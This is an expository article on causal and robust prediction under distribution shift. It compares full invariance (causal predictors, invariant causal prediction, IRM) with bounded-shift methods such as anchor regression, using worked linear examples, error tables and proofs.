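# Trading invariance against accuracy when distribution shifts are bounded

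## The choice between stable and accurate prediction

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it is later applied to. It can arise when a hospital adopts a risk score that another hospital developed, or when a bank applies last year's default model to this year's borrowers. Accuracy often falls because some relationships in the training data held only where those data came from. One remedy is to build the predictor solely from relationships that hold everywhere. But a relationship that varies from place to place can still be quite informative, and ignoring it reduces accuracy wherever it holds. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, found a tradeoff between stability and average performance, and concluded that the right degree of stability depends on how worried one is about large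 shifts.

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, in which all data follow one distribution. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two examples of data from several environments: data from ten countries, and economic data that an analyst divides into blocks of consecutive time. In both cases, the training data cover a few environments, but the predictor has to work in others, namely the remaining countries or the economy in future years.

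*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts the probability of a claim from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features have a causal effect on them. A customer who wants a lower premium can add safety features, which changes both the predicted and the true risk, or choose another colour, which changes only the prediction. The number of safety features is a stable feature, meaning that its relationship with the target is the same in every environment under consideration. Colour is an unstable feature, because it helps to predict the target but its relationship with the target changes between environments. If hardly any customers choose a colour to lower their premium, though, colour stays informative, and an insurer who ignores it loses accuracy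 for little benefit.

### Mechanisms, confounders and instruments

Saying what changes between environments, and what stays put, requires a model of how the data arise. The usual one is a set of structural equations. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, for example

$$Y := f(X, \varepsilon_Y).$$

The sign $:=$ marks a direction that an ordinary equation lacks, since changing $X$ from outside changes $Y$ but not the reverse. A variable's mechanism is the process that generates it from its direct causes. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, sets out the assumption that mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that an outside force can alter one without disturbing the rest. This assumption makes the equations useful for prediction under change. A shift here is a change in one or more mechanisms between training and deployment. If the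 shift changes only how $X$ arises, the equation for $Y$ still holds, which is why predicting a variable from its causes is appealing.

Ordinary regression does not in general recover that equation because of hidden confounders, which are unobserved variables that influence both the inputs and the target. Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients and nobody records how sick the patients were. A regression of mortality on dose then attributes part of the illness's effect to the dose. This helps prediction inside the training hospital, where dose is a clue to severity, but harms it once the hospital changes its dosing rule. More data on dose and mortality alone cannot solve the problem, since Jakobsen constructs two linear models in which $X$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution but the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ differs.

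An instrument can separate the two parts. It is an observed variable that is associated with $X$ (relevance) and has no connection with $Y$ except through $X$ (exogeneity). Suppose that moving the instrument by one unit raises both $X$ and $Y$ by one unit on average. The causal coefficient of $X$ must then be 1, because the confounder is independent of the instrument and averages out of the comparison. Environments can serve as instruments, as Bühlmann explains, provided that they do not act directly on the target or on the hidden confounder. An anchor is an observed outside variable, such as a hospital identifier, that produces differences between environments but need not meet the exogeneity condition.

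A predictor's worst-case error over a set of shifts is its largest expected squared error under any shift in the set. A robust predictor makes this error as small as possible, so the choice of predictor depends on which shifts are in the set. If the set contains only the training distribution, the best linear predictor is ordinary least squares, the pooled predictor, which minimizes average error over all the training data. If the set contains arbitrarily strong interventions on the inputs that leave the target's own mechanism intact, the best choice is the causal predictor, which uses the target's direct causes with their causal coefficients. Jakobsen presents these as the two extreme solutions of a single problem. A bounded shift is one whose size, and usually also direction, is limited in advance, and a set of such shifts lies between the two extremes.

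### What full invariance costs

Full invariance is the requirement that a predictor use only relationships that hold in every environment. Under squared error its price has a short formula. Let $S$ stand for the stable features and $U$ for the unstable ones. The best prediction from $S$ alone is the conditional mean $E[Y \mid S]$, and its error is the variance in $Y$ that $S$ leaves unexplained; Kühne and colleagues use this expression for the deployment error of any predictor that rests on an invariant set of inputs. Someone who also had $U$, and who knew how $U$ relates to $Y$ in the deployment environment, could do better. The difference is

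$$\text{price} = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)] - E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S, U)],$$

with both expectations taken at deployment. The law of total variance turns this into $E\big[(E[Y \mid S,U] - E[Y \mid S])^2\big]$, the mean squared distance between the two predictions. So the price is never negative, and it is high when the unstable features would move the prediction a long way.

The second term of the formula is a benchmark that a predictor fitted on old data reaches only if nothing relevant has shifted. Otherwise, relying on the old relationship between $U$ and $Y$ adds error, which can exceed the accuracy lost by choosing the stable predictor. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works through a stylized model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The target is the sum of the causes plus noise,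 and each symptom is the target plus further noise. All noise terms have variance 1. Between training and deployment, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount $t$, while the other symptom keeps its mechanism.

A linear predictor that uses only the causes has error 1 at every $t$. Adding the symptom that did not shift halves the error to 1/2 at every $t$, so a stable feature need not be a cause. Using all four inputs with their training coefficients gives an error of $1/3 + t^2/9$. The $t^2/9$ term appears because the fitted predictor puts a weight of one third on the shifted symptom, so a shift of $t$ in that symptom moves the prediction by $t/3$. With no shift, full invariance increases the error by $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$ for someone who knows the largest stable set, and by $2/3$ for someone who uses only the causes. (For linear predictors, residual variance replaces conditional variance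 in the formula for this increase.) The four-input predictor remains the most accurate of the three until $t$ reaches $\sqrt{3/2}$, about 1.22.

In that model, the stable predictor leaves out an input that the accurate one uses. A predictor can also keep every input and sacrifice accuracy for invariance by giving an input a different coefficient from the one that fits best. This happens when a single input both has a causal effect on the outcome and provides information about a hidden confounder.

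### A running example with one input

The standard illustration comes from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*. It has one input, one target, one hidden confounder $H$ and one anchor $A$, which equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The confounder and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. In training,

$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

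$A$ might label two hospitals with different typical levels of $X$. At deployment, a fixed shift $t$, unknown in advance, replaces $A$, so that $X := t + H + \varepsilon_X$. The equation for $Y$ stays the same.

Consider predictors of the form $bX$. (They need no intercept, since both variables average zero in training.) Substituting the equations into the prediction error gives

$$Y - bX = (1-b)\,t + (3-b)\,H + (1-b)\,\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

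The coefficient of $H$ is $3-b$ because $H$ enters $Y$ three times over, twice directly and once by way of $X$. The three random terms are independent with variance 1, so the expected squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

$$\text{error}(b, t) = (b-1)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

Three values of $b$ are worth comparing. The causal coefficient is 1, and an analyst can find it by using $A$ as an instrument. The averages of $X$ and $Y$ both rise by 2 from one hospital to the other, which gives a ratio of 1. The pooled coefficient is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$, which is 5/3. It exceeds 1 because a high $X$ is evidence of a high $H$. Adjusting for $A$, by comparing patients only within the same hospital, gives a coefficient of 2. Within a hospital, $H$ accounts for a larger share of the variation in $X$, so $X$ predicts $H$ better.

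With these values, the formula gives an error of 5 for the causal coefficient at every $t$, $29/9 + 4t^2/9$ (about $3.22 + 0.44t^2$) for the pooled coefficient, and $3 + t^2$ for the coefficient after adjustment.

| Size of shift, $\lvert t \rvert$ | Causal, $b = 1$ | Pooled, $b = 5/3$ | Adjusted for $A$, $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.22 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.22 | 12 |
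| 5 | 5 | 14.33 | 28 |

The pooled predictor beats the causal one when $4t^2/9$ is less than $16/9$, that is, when $|t|$ is below 2. The training shifts had size 1, so the causal coefficient predicts better only when the deployment shift is more than twice as large as any in the training data. Beyond that point, the pooled error keeps growing with the square of the shift, without limit. In simulations with several inputs, Kühne and colleagues similarly found that a predictor using all variables did well under weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the interventions grew stronger.

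Feature selection cannot produce the stable predictor here. In an environment with shift $t$, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is $2X - t$. The intercept of this line changes with the environment, so $X$ counts as an unstable feature. Dropping $X$ does not help, because the mean of $Y$ is $t$, which also changes. The residual $Y - X$ equals $2H + \varepsilon_Y$, so it has the same distribution in every environment, with variance 5. The causal predictor uses $X$ but ignores the information $X$ carries about $H$. With no shift, this raises the mean squared error from 3 to 5, an increase equal to two fifths of the causal predictor's error.

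Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, of the three coefficients, the adjusted one (2) minimizes worst-case error if there will be no shift, the pooled one (5/3) if the shift will be at most 1 in size, and the causal one (1) if the shift may be any size. For intermediate cases, none of the three is best. If the shift will be at most $t = 1.8$, the value they use, the worst-case error is 5 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for the pooled one and 6.24 for the adjusted one, but 4.24 for a coefficient of about 1.38.

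### Five positions and where they part

Researchers disagree about how to handle this tradeoff. Advocates of full invariance would use only what holds in every environment and accept lower accuracy in return for stability. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) makes this case for settings where unstable coefficients vary widely between tasks. A second camp would protect against shifts up to a chosen size, as anchor regression does. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) also do this in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, using a set of shifts built from the differences between two training environments. Others would rely on a stronger penalty on large coefficients (heavier regularization), which in the running example would pull 5/3 down toward 1, or past it if the penalty is too strong. A fourth group would train on every available feature and not worry about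 invariance. Kostin and colleagues give this view some support with their observation that plain training frequently outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. A fifth group would keep the unstable features and re-learn their relationship with the target at deployment.

Much of the disagreement is about how large shifts are in practice. Rothenhäusler and colleagues hold that they are seldom arbitrarily large, and that exact invariance is therefore too conservative. Choosing the causal coefficient makes sense for someone who expects $|t|$ to reach 5, but not for someone who expects it to stay below 2.

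The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the shift moves the hidden confounder $H$ by $t$ instead of moving $X$. By the same algebra, the causal coefficient then has an error of $5 + 4t^2$, compared with $3 + t^2$ for the coefficient 2, so the supposedly safe predictor is worse at every $t$. A method that learns which directions to protect against from the training environments offers no guarantee against shifts in directions absent from those environments.

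It may also be hard to choose the strength of protection in advance. Bühlmann suggests either deciding beforehand how much perturbation to expect or holding out whole environments and checking the worst error on them. The first option requires knowledge the deployer may lack, and the second assumes that the held-out environments differ from the rest about as much as future ones will.

Finally, the choice depends on what data arrive at deployment. In the running example, a batch of new inputs without outcomes is enough to estimate $t$, since $t$ is the average of $X$. The predictor $2X - t$ then has error 3 however large the shift, so it is no longer worth giving up accuracy for invariance. But this works only because the shift acted on $X$. If it had acted on $H$, the average of $X$ would have moved in the same way, and the correction would have raised the error from $3 + t^2$ to $3 + 4t^2$.

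## The case for using only relationships that never change

A deployer must know which variable a shift acted on in order to correct for it, and must know roughly how large the shift will be in order to choose a level of protection. The argument for full invariance is that often nobody knows either, and the causal predictor has the same error whatever happens to the inputs. Its error on the training data therefore also predicts its error at deployment.

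### Optimality in the worst case

Bühlmann traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognized in 1943 that a target keeps the same relationship with its direct causes when outside forces change those causes. This holds as long as the target's own mechanism does not change and its noise is independent of the causes.

Let $S$ be a set of inputs for which the distribution of $Y$ given $S$ is the same in every environment, and let $f_S$ be the predictor $E[Y \mid S]$. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* shows that if deployment may bring any distribution that preserves this conditional distribution, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than $f_S$.

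To prove this, take any rival predictor $f$ and any permitted distribution $Q$. Construct a second distribution $P$ that keeps the joint distribution of $S$ and $Y$ from $Q$ but draws $N$ independently of both. $P$ is also permitted, and under $P$ the inputs in $N$ are pure noise, so the rival cannot beat the best predictor based on $S$:

$$\text{error}_P(f) \;\ge\; \text{error}_P(f_S) \;=\; \text{error}_Q(f_S).$$

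The equality holds because the error of $f_S$ involves only $S$ and $Y$. So for every distribution that is bad for $f_S$, there is one at least as bad for $f$.

The proof uses only one kind of shift, which removes the link between $N$ and everything else. The link doesn't have to reverse. For the insurer in the earlier example, it would be enough for customers to start choosing car colours at random. But if shifts can only weaken the link, not remove it, $P$ is no longer a permitted distribution and the proof fails.

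When there is no hidden confounder, the direct causes of $Y$ are one such set $S$. With a hidden confounder, there may be no suitable set, as in the running example, but a version of the result still holds for coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues state that, in linear models, the causal coefficients minimize worst-case error if the permitted shifts include all interventions on variables other than $Y$.

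### What the guarantee assumes

The target's own mechanism must stay the same. Suppose that a shift in the running example adds $t$ to the equation for $Y$ and leaves $X$ centred on zero. The error then becomes

$$(b-1)^2 + (3-b)^2 + 1 + t^2.$$

The shift adds $t^2$ to every predictor's error. The causal coefficient has error $5 + t^2$ and the coefficient 2 has error $3 + t^2$, so the causal coefficient is less accurate and gives no protection against the shift. The case for the causal coefficient also requires that hidden confounders not shift, since a shift in $H$ leaves it with a larger error than the coefficient 2.

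An analyst can test whether a relationship is the same across the training environments, but can only assume that it will hold in the next one. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* acknowledges this and argues that nobody can prove anything useful about an unseen environment without some such assumption. A stable symptom improved predictions in the skin cancer model, but *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a predictor using all the stable information can have a larger worst-case error than one using only part of it. The paper proposes estimating the worst-case error for each subset of stable features and choosing the subset with the smallest.

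Stable predictors can have lower average error as well as lower worst-case error. Suppose that one input is an effect of the target, $Z = cY + \text{noise}$, and that each environment draws its own $c$ from a distribution with mean zero. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proves that the pooled predictor's average error in a new environment is at least as large as that of the predictor that ignores $Z$. The pooled weight on $Z$ reflects only which environments happened to be in the training data. If the mean of $c$ is not zero, the stable predictor is guaranteed a lower average error only when $c$ varies enough. This advantage comes from having few training environments. With very many, the pooled predictor by construction minimizes average error among linear predictors over environments of this kind.

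The same paper's experiments are consistent with this. One set used data from yeast with single genes deleted, and the task was to predict one gene's activity after the deletion of another. Pooling did well on the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target gene. In 269 others, the deleted gene was only correlated with the target, and a predictor built on an estimated invariant set made fewer severe errors than pooling. The researchers picked those 269 for their strong correlations, which makes them hard for pooling. On a dataset of pupils from different schools, the invariant method did no better than pooling, perhaps because the schools differed too little.

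### Two attempts to find invariant relationships

The theorem is of little use to someone who does not know which relationships are invariant. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, reverses Haavelmo's reasoning by inferring causes from invariance. For every subset of the inputs, it tests whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in all training environments. It then keeps only the inputs common to every subset that passes. If the tests are valid at the 5 percent level and there are no hidden confounders, all the selected inputs are direct causes with at least 95 percent probability.

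The guarantee holds even if the environments do not differ, because the empty subset then passes and the method selects nothing. The method is conservative, which makes it more useful for discovering causes than for prediction. In an application to 6,170 yeast genes described by Bühlmann, it found only eight causal links, six of which matched strong effects in held-out deletion experiments. When it selects no inputs, it can only predict the average. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* therefore keeps whichever passing subset predicts best on validation data, even if it contains inputs that are not causes. Both methods may have to test every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input.

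Selecting a subset of inputs also makes little sense for images or text, where no single pixel or word is a stable feature. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead tries to learn a representation of the data on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In addition to minimizing the ordinary error, the practical version penalizes the squared size of the gradient of each environment's error with respect to the classifier. This gradient is zero wherever the classifier is optimal. A related method, risk extrapolation (VREx), penalizes differences in error between environments.

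IRM works on the kind of problem it was designed for. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label at test time. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary network was 86 percent accurate in training and 14 percent at test, while IRM was 71 and 65 percent accurate. The results were less favourable on eight graph datasets, most of them from drug discovery, where IRM scored below ordinary training on seven, although most of the gaps were within the variation between random seeds. This fits the benchmark results that Kostin and colleagues describe.

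One theoretical reason for such weak results is that IRM fails to recover the best invariant predictor when there are too few training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this in 2021, and Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), who favour causal methods, cite the result in *Position*. Methods that look for equal errors across environments also need the causal predictor's own error to be equal everywhere, which would not hold if one hospital recorded outcomes less reliably than the others. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that when this condition does hold, and the inputs vary enough, the causal predictor has a lower error than any other predictor whose error is equal everywhere.

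### Does causal reasoning remove the conflict?

Binkyte and colleagues argue that causal reasoning resolves the conflict between robustness and accuracy. In their account, the conflict arises because a robust model must rely on relationships that are stable across environments, while any correlation can improve accuracy on the training distribution, including those that will fail elsewhere. A causal model separates stable relationships from unstable ones, so a designer can keep only the stable ones. The designer should then judge the model by its interventional accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the distributions that result from a stated set of changes, instead of on the training distribution.

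This is sound advice for someone who expects such changes, but it replaces average training error with a different measure of error. The pooled predictor minimizes average training error by definition, so the causal predictor cannot do better on that measure. If no shift occurs, a deployer who uses the causal coefficient still bears the full loss of accuracy from invariance, whichever measure guided the choice. The argument also equates stable relationships with causal ones, although the stable symptom in the skin cancer model is an effect of the disease.

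Binkyte and colleagues support their position with a simulation that seems to contradict this. The task is to predict readmission within 30 days for 6,000 simulated patients in three hospitals. The patients' data include age group, a laboratory value, insurance type and an imaging artefact that differs between hospitals. A model restricted to causally justified inputs was the most accurate of five, ahead of a plain logistic regression on all four variables. However, the causal model also received the hospital's identity, which affects readmission through local policy. The other models could infer the hospital only from the noisy artefact, a difference that Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from the extra input, and the fair comparison would be with a plain regression that also had it.

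A method that used less causal knowledge but trained on four additional synthetic hospitals did better than the causal model on the held-out hospital. We would expect this from the theorem's conditions, because each hospital's policy directly affects readmission and no model had been trained on the held-out hospital's policy.

### Invariance from a single environment

Most of these methods need several training environments, and they learn little when those environments are alike. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs only one environment. Suppose $Y := g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, with noise independent of the causal prediction $g_0(X)$. The causal predictor's expected squared error is then the same for high predictions as for low ones. Other predictors generally lack this property, which can be checked with a single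 dataset.

For a candidate predictor $g$, let $R = (Y - g(X))^2$. Keeping only the cases with predictions below a threshold $s$ produces a synthetic environment, and the method compares the error there with the error overall. Its penalty averages the squared discrepancy over thresholds, with $s$ following the distribution of the predictions:

$$T(g) = E_s\Big[\big(E[R\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}] - E[R]\,P(g(X)\le s)\big)^2\Big].$$

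The predictor minimizes $E[R] + \lambda T(g)$. With $\lambda = 0$ it is the pooled predictor. As $\lambda$ grows it approaches the causal predictor, provided that no other predictor with a zero penalty makes predictions that correlate with the noise. Nobody can test that condition in general. It can fail when inputs and target are jointly Gaussian, because the least-squares residual is then independent of the inputs and ordinary regression already has a penalty of zero. Within either hospital of the running example, the method would return the coefficient 2 for any $\lambda$.

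Yang and colleagues used noise with two peaks in their simulations. The target is $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon_Y$, and the second input is an effect of the target, $X_2 = 0.5Y + \varepsilon_2$, so the causal coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 2 and 0. With no shift, the pooled predictor's error was 2.86 and the new method's was 4.01, which is 40 percent higher. Under three different changes to the mechanism of $X_2$, the pooled predictor's error rose to between 8.93 and 13.86, while the new method's stayed at about 4.

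A second simulation added an anchor $A$, equal to $-1$, 0 or 1, that moves the unstable input only slightly: $X_2 = 0.5Y + \varepsilon_2 + 0.3A$. It compared the new method with two that protect against bounded shifts. Anchor regression penalizes the part of the prediction error that the anchor explains, and DRIG penalizes differences in error between environments.

| Method | Worst-case error | Distance from causal coefficients |
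|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| Synthetic environments, ignoring $A$ | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| Synthetic environments, within each value of $A$ | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| True causal coefficients | 4.01 | 0 |

The bounded methods did poorly because the anchor term $0.3A$ has a variance of only 0.06, about 1.4 percent of the variance of $X_2$. A predictor that gives $X_2$ the weight $w$ therefore has an anchor-related error of only $0.06w^2$, and penalizing it barely discourages reliance on $X_2$. Anchor regression multiplies this error by its protection strength $\gamma$, which sets the size of the shifts it guards against relative to those in training. But the harshest test shift replaced $0.5Y$ with $-Y$, a change with a mean square of about 18, or 300 times the anchor's contribution. A large enough $\gamma$ would still drive the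 weight on $X_2$ to zero with unlimited data, although in a finite sample a very large $\gamma$ also magnifies chance correlations between the anchor and the target.

These figures show what each method could achieve at its best setting, because the researchers chose the parameter values that gave the lowest worst-case error on the test data. Someone deploying a model would not have those data, and Yang and colleagues offer no rule for choosing $\lambda$ without them, though the choice matters. In a simulation with a neural network, the learned predictor was closest to the causal one at $\lambda = 100$ or 500, but at 10,000 it was further from the causal predictor than the pooled one was.

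The ranking also depends on how varied the training data are. On gene-expression data from human cells, the methods predicted one gene's activity in the 50 experiments where ordinary regression did worst, each of which had suppressed a different gene. With one gene-suppression experiment in the training data, the new method had a worst-case error of 0.731 and DRIG had 0.993. With five, DRIG had the lower error, 0.705 against 0.731. The researchers again used the test data for tuning.

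### When invariance penalties discard stable features

A penalty meant to remove unstable features can also remove stable ones, which Wang and colleagues call over-invariance. This happens when some of the stable features predict the target as well as all of them do in training, but not at deployment. For example, if two laboratory tests always agree in the training hospitals, a model can ignore one of them without losing accuracy there. It then loses accuracy in a new hospital where the test it kept is less reliable.

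Wang and colleagues tested for the effect using generated data with eight stable inputs and eight unstable ones. The stable inputs came in four pairs with different amounts of noise. The unstable inputs agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in training and 30 percent at test. The researchers trained networks with IRM and VREx. Then, for each stable pair, they set all other inputs to zero and measured the size of the resulting representation. The sizes differed widely between pairs, and in extreme cases approached zero, although all four pairs were equally stable. The comparison is between inputs to the same network, so it does not by itself prove that the penalty caused the neglect.

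The Colored MNIST results are more direct evidence. On digits without colour, the ordinary network was right 70.7 percent of the time and the IRM network 66.7 percent. Colour could neither help nor mislead there, so the difference suggests that the IRM network had learned less about the shapes.

To encourage the network to retain more detail, DivIL adds a second training objective that rewards it for telling individual examples apart. On Colored MNIST, this raised IRM's test accuracy only from 65.3 to 66.4 percent. The gain was larger on a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On sentences from unfamiliar sources, accuracy was 54.7 percent with ordinary training, 55.5 with IRM and 59.2 with DivIL. Training with the added objective but no invariance penalty reached 57.1 percent, so more than half of the improvement over ordinary training did not depend on invariance.

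## Protecting against shifts up to a chosen size: anchor regression

Anchor regression partly removes a predictor's dependence on the environment, and the user sets how much it removes by choosing one number, the protection strength γ. Methods such as IRM try to remove that dependence entirely, however small the future shifts turn out to be. For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved exactly which shifts each value of γ protects against.

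### The objective

Let $R = Y - X^\top b$ be the residual of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, where all variables have mean zero. Let $P_A R$ be the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor explains. If the anchor identifies hospitals, $P_A R$ is simply the average residual in the patient's own hospital. Anchor regression chooses the $b$ that minimizes

$$E\big[(R - P_A R)^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[(P_A R)^2\big].$$

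The unweighted term measures how much the errors vary among patients of the same hospital, and the term with γ measures errors that a whole hospital shares. Suppose a model of length of stay predicts, on average, two days too many in one hospital and two days too few in another of the same size. Then $E[(P_A R)^2] = 4$, which adds $4\gamma$ to the objective. A shared error suggests that the predictor relies on something that differs between the hospitals, and the error would grow if that difference widened.

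The two parts of the residual are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the ordinary squared error. The objective is therefore also

$$E[R^2] + (\gamma - 1)\,E\big[(P_A R)^2\big],$$

which is least squares plus a penalty. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, use this form for patient data from nine databases.

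At $\gamma = 0$, errors shared by a whole hospital do not count toward the loss, and the result is the coefficient adjusted for $A$. At $\gamma = 1$, the penalty disappears, and the result is the pooled predictor. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the predictor must first bring the average residual in every hospital as close to zero as possible, and only then reduce errors within hospitals. If the anchor is a valid instrument with enough separate components to determine every coefficient, this limit is the causal predictor, which econometricians estimate by two-stage least squares.

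Jakobsen noticed that, on finite samples, anchor regression estimators coincide with the K-class estimators, which econometricians developed in the 1950s to estimate causal effects. Jakobsen then proved that K-class estimators in general minimize worst-case error under bounded interventions on outside variables.

### Computing it with ordinary least squares

Anchor regression needs no special software. Let $\Pi_A$ be the matrix that replaces each observation with its prediction from the anchor, which for hospitals means the hospital average. The user transforms the data as follows and then runs ordinary least squares of $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde X$:

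$$\tilde X = (I - \Pi_A)X + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi_A X, \qquad \tilde Y = (I - \Pi_A)Y + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi_A Y.$$

The transformation leaves each patient's deviation from the hospital average unchanged and multiplies the differences between hospital averages by $\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4$, the averages differ twice as much as in the real data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificially perturbed, and they warn that the usual p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid. When there are more inputs than observations, one can add a lasso penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients.

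Small environments limit how much protection the user can get. With $n$ patients in a hospital, the average residual contains sampling noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance within the hospital. Its square therefore overstates the true squared average by $\sigma^2/n$. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows that this limits the effective protection strength to at most $n$ when the environments are of equal size. The effective strength is roughly $\gamma/(1 + \gamma/n)$, so a user with 20 patients per hospital who sets $\gamma = 100$ gets an effective strength of about 17.

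### The worst-case theorem

The guarantee rests on a linear model in which the anchor may move any of the variables. If the vector $Z$ lists the inputs $X$, the target $Y$ and the confounder $H$, the model is

$$Z = BZ + MA + \varepsilon.$$

The matrix $B$ contains the causal coefficients that link the variables, and the shift matrix $M$ contains the effects of the anchor on each of them. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $A$. At deployment a shift $v$ replaces $MA$, while $B$ and the distribution of the noise stay the same. Write $E_v$ for the expectation under that shift. Then for every $b$ and every $\gamma \ge 0$,

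$$E\big[(R - P_A R)^2\big] + \gamma\,E\big[(P_A R)^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C^\gamma} E_v[R^2],$$

$$C^\gamma = \{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M E[AA^\top] M^\top\}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalues. A shift therefore belongs to $C^\gamma$ if, along every direction, it is at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times the root-mean-square size of the training shifts along that direction. For example, setting $\gamma = 4$ protects against shifts up to twice as large as the typical ones in training.

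The left side of the theorem involves only the training distribution of $X$, $Y$ and $A$, so an analyst can minimize the worst-case error over $C^\gamma$ without knowing $B$ or $M$ and without observing the confounder.

The proof takes a few lines. Solving the model for the variables gives $(I - B)^{-1}(\varepsilon + v)$, so each variable is a linear function of noise plus shift. The residual is a linear combination of $X$ and $Y$, and therefore $R = w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$ for some vector $w$ that depends on $b$. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, which removes the cross term:

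$$E_v[R^2] = E[(w^\top \varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2.$$

By the definition of $C^\gamma$, the largest possible value of $(w^\top v)^2$ is $\gamma\, w^\top M E[AA^\top] M^\top w = \gamma\,E[(w^\top MA)^2]$. The shift in the training data is $MA$, so the anchor explains the part $w^\top MA$ of the residual, and the remainder is $w^\top\varepsilon$. Substituting $P_A R$ for $w^\top MA$ and $R - P_A R$ for $w^\top\varepsilon$ gives the theorem.

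The same algebra also covers someone who cares about average error instead of the worst case. Let $v$ be random and independent of the noise. The last term of the equation then becomes $w^\top E[vv^\top]\, w$. If $E[vv^\top] = \gamma M E[AA^\top] M^\top$, the expected error is again equal to the anchor regression objective. A hospital chain that expects the mean square of future shifts to be five times what it was in training should therefore choose $\gamma = 5$, even if it wants only the lowest average error over many deployments. Pooling minimizes average error when future shifts have the same second moment as past ones. (A single deployment with an unusually large shift can of course still have an error far above the average.)

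Rothenhäusler and colleagues assumed that the noise is independent of the anchor, which rules out some hospitals having noisier data than others. Londschien proves that noise and anchor only need to be uncorrelated, so noise levels may differ. The guarantee then applies to the noise level averaged over the training environments, and the error in a particularly noisy hospital can exceed the guaranteed bound.

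### The running example along the whole path

In the running example, the average of both $X$ and $Y$ is $A$ in each hospital. The transformation therefore produces

$$\tilde X = \sqrt\gamma A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad \tilde Y = \sqrt\gamma A + 3H + \varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The covariance of $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ is $\gamma + 4$ and the variance of $\tilde X$ is $\gamma + 2$. The anchor regression coefficient is their ratio,

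$$b^\gamma = \frac{\gamma + 4}{\gamma + 2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\gamma = 0$ to 5/3 at $\gamma = 1$ and 9/7 at $\gamma = 5$, and approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows. Putting $b^\gamma$ into the error formula for this example and rearranging gives

$$\text{error}(b^\gamma, t) = 3 + \frac{2\gamma^2}{(\gamma+2)^2} + \frac{4}{(\gamma+2)^2}\,t^2.$$

The middle term is the error that protection adds when there is no shift, and the factor in front of $t^2$ is the predictor's sensitivity to a shift.

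| Size of shift, $\lvert t \rvert$ | $\gamma = 0$ ($b = 2$) | $\gamma = 1$ ($b = 1.67$) | $\gamma = 5$ ($b = 1.29$) | $\gamma \to \infty$ ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ | 8 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ | 15 | 8.56 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 28 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

Moving from $\gamma = 0$ to $\gamma = 5$ reduces the sensitivity from 1 to 0.08, which is 92 percent of the way to full invariance. It adds 1.02 to the error without a shift, about half the 2 that full invariance adds. Removing the last 0.08 of sensitivity would add another 0.98. The exact figures are specific to this example, but they show why stopping partway can be attractive, since most of the stability comes early.

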